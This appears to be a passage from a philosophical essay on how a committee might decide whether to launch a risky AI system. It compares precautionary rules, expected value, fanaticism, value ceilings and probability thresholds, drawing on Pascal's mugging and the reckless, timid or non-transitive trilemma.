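With only two options, the first step never changes the result, because an option that is worse under every probability also has the lower minimum. With three options it can change the result, and not always toward caution. Suppose there are two designs for an AI system, one safe and the other certain to cause a catastrophe, and the committee knows only that the first design has between a 5% and a 95% chance of being the safe one. There is no background risk, so refraining is worth 1. Whatever the true probability, one of the designs has an expected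 value of at least 5, so the committee discards refraining in the first step. It then has to launch one of the designs, although the expected value of each could be as low as 0.5. It would have refrained under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule alone.

Bartha's model, which reverses the order, would also have the committee refrain. Stewart expects committed supporters of precaution to prefer Bartha's order and supporters of expected value to prefer his own. Some people will want to give neither safety nor expected value absolute priority, and will accept a small loss in one for a large gain in the other. Stewart does not know whether anyone can state such a view both precisely and coherently.

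Peterson would apply precaution to people's beliefs instead of their decision rule. In 2006, the organizers of a London drug trial gave six healthy volunteers a new antibody at almost the same time, and all six became critically ill. If the organizers had presumed the drug dangerous until they had sound evidence that it was safe, they might have treated one volunteer at a time. For AI, such a presumption raises the committee's estimate of *p* but doesn't change the cut-off, *p*\*. It conflicts with no principle of choice, but if the cut-off is 90%, treating a 10% risk as 30% would not change the vote.

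### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A committee that uses expected value trades risks against benefits without any of these contradictions. The difficulty is that its cut-off formula implies a large enough benefit can justify any risk short of certainty. For example, if success is worth a billion times the status quo, a one-in-a-billion chance of survival is enough.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the general view *fanaticism*. On this view, however good a guaranteed outcome is, some tiny probability of a vastly greater good is better, and however bad an outcome is, some tiny probability of a far greater disaster is worse. In Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of receiving it outweighs the money. A developer could persuade the committee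 in the same way by promising a sufficiently wonderful future, regardless of the safety test results.

Phillips-Robins argues that far-fetched claims lose credibility as their stakes grow. That solves the problem here only if credibility falls at least as fast as the promised value rises, and nothing guarantees that. Buchak's kind of risk aversion doesn't solve it either. If the committee squares its probabilities, a one-in-a-billion chance of survival needs a prize of about a billion billion instead of a billion, but some prize is still large enough.

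In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that expected value has unattractive implications, but so do its alternatives. Suppose humanity is certain of a future worth 1 and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of a future worth 10, with catastrophe otherwise. It can then repeat the swap as often as it likes, each time multiplying the value of the future by ten and the chance of survival by 0.999. Each swap looks favourable, but after 50,000 of them humanity has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving.

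A committee that accepts every swap and has transitive preferences must prefer the final gamble to the safe future. Beckstead and Thomas call this preference *reckless*. A committee is *timid* if at some point it refuses a tiny increase in risk, however large the next prize. They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive.

Expected value with no limit on value is reckless. Literal maxipok is as timid as a rule can be, with or without a tie-break. The rule that ignores small differences in risk is non-transitive. Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of extreme timidity and recklessness. The timid person stays at home and runs out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, while the reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party that only a lottery win could pay for.

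### A ceiling on value

Expected value stops being reckless if value has a ceiling, as in some versions of Jones's model. No promise can then be worth more than the ceiling, so the mugger eventually can't make up for a low probability by promising more. But the rule becomes timid near the top. If the ceiling is 10 and humanity already has a future worth 9.99, the committee should refuse any risk above 0.1%, even for a future with a billion times as many happy people.

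A ceiling also makes the decision depend on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose a total value of *v* counts as *v*/(*v* + 10), which can never exceed 1. If nothing outside humanity's future matters, the status quo counts as 0.09 and success as 0.5, and the cut-off without background risk is 82%. If the past or a distant galaxy also contains a value of 1,000 that the launch cannot affect, the cut-off rises to almost 90%. Two committees with the same evidence about AI could therefore vote differently because they disagree about how much value exists elsewhere in the universe.

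The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, makes this point in his Indology argument. It seems absurd that we should have to learn how well people in ancient India lived before deciding what to do about the future. Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument about strange dependence on distant places and times. The committee could avoid the problem by applying the ceiling only to humanity's future, but would then need a reason for leaving out everyone else.

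Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism too. One conflict arises when a launch has no upper limit on its value. Suppose it is worth 2 with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every actual result is finite, so the committee would always give up what it got, even a trillion, to take the same gamble again. It would also accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance to take the gamble once, since the expected value would still be infinite.

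### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The committee could instead keep value unlimited and treat any probability below some threshold as zero. This protects it from the mugger but does little to limit the AI risk it would accept. With a threshold of one in a million, a committee facing a large enough prize would still launch at a 99.9999% risk of catastrophe, and with a threshold of 1% it would still launch at 99%. In the shared example, where success is worth 10, neither threshold changes the cut-off of 90%.

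Ignoring small probabilities can also make people careless. If a developer ignores a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe each time its system performs a task, and the system performs a million tasks a day, the chance of a catastrophe within a week is about 97%. To avoid this, the developer has to add up the risk across tasks before comparing it with the threshold, but the rule doesn't specify how many tasks to include.

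How people describe the outcomes matters too. A 10% risk of catastrophe consists of countless specific ways for things to go wrong, each with a probability below one in a million. If the committee compared each one with the threshold separately, it would ignore the whole 10%. It can avoid this by grouping all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, but the rule still conflicts with dominance. Under the rule, a free off switch that would save humanity with a probability of one in ten million is worth nothing, so the committee is indifferent to including it, even though dominance requires it to do so.

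Petra Kosonen argues, according to a forum summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, that the case for longtermism survives even if people discount small probabilities. This is plausible for AI, since most published estimates of the danger are far above one in a million.

Following any of these rules thus means giving up something attractive. A committee that puts catastrophe first must refuse some trades that almost everyone would make, and one that ignores small differences in risk can end up with cyclic preferences. A committee that uses expected value must either accept fanatical gambles or adopt a ceiling or a threshold, each of which has odd consequences. Peterson takes his theorem as a reason to abandon precaution, while Boyer-Kassem takes it as a reason to abandon the Archimedean condition. Both responses are consistent, and the proofs give no reason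 to prefer one over the other.
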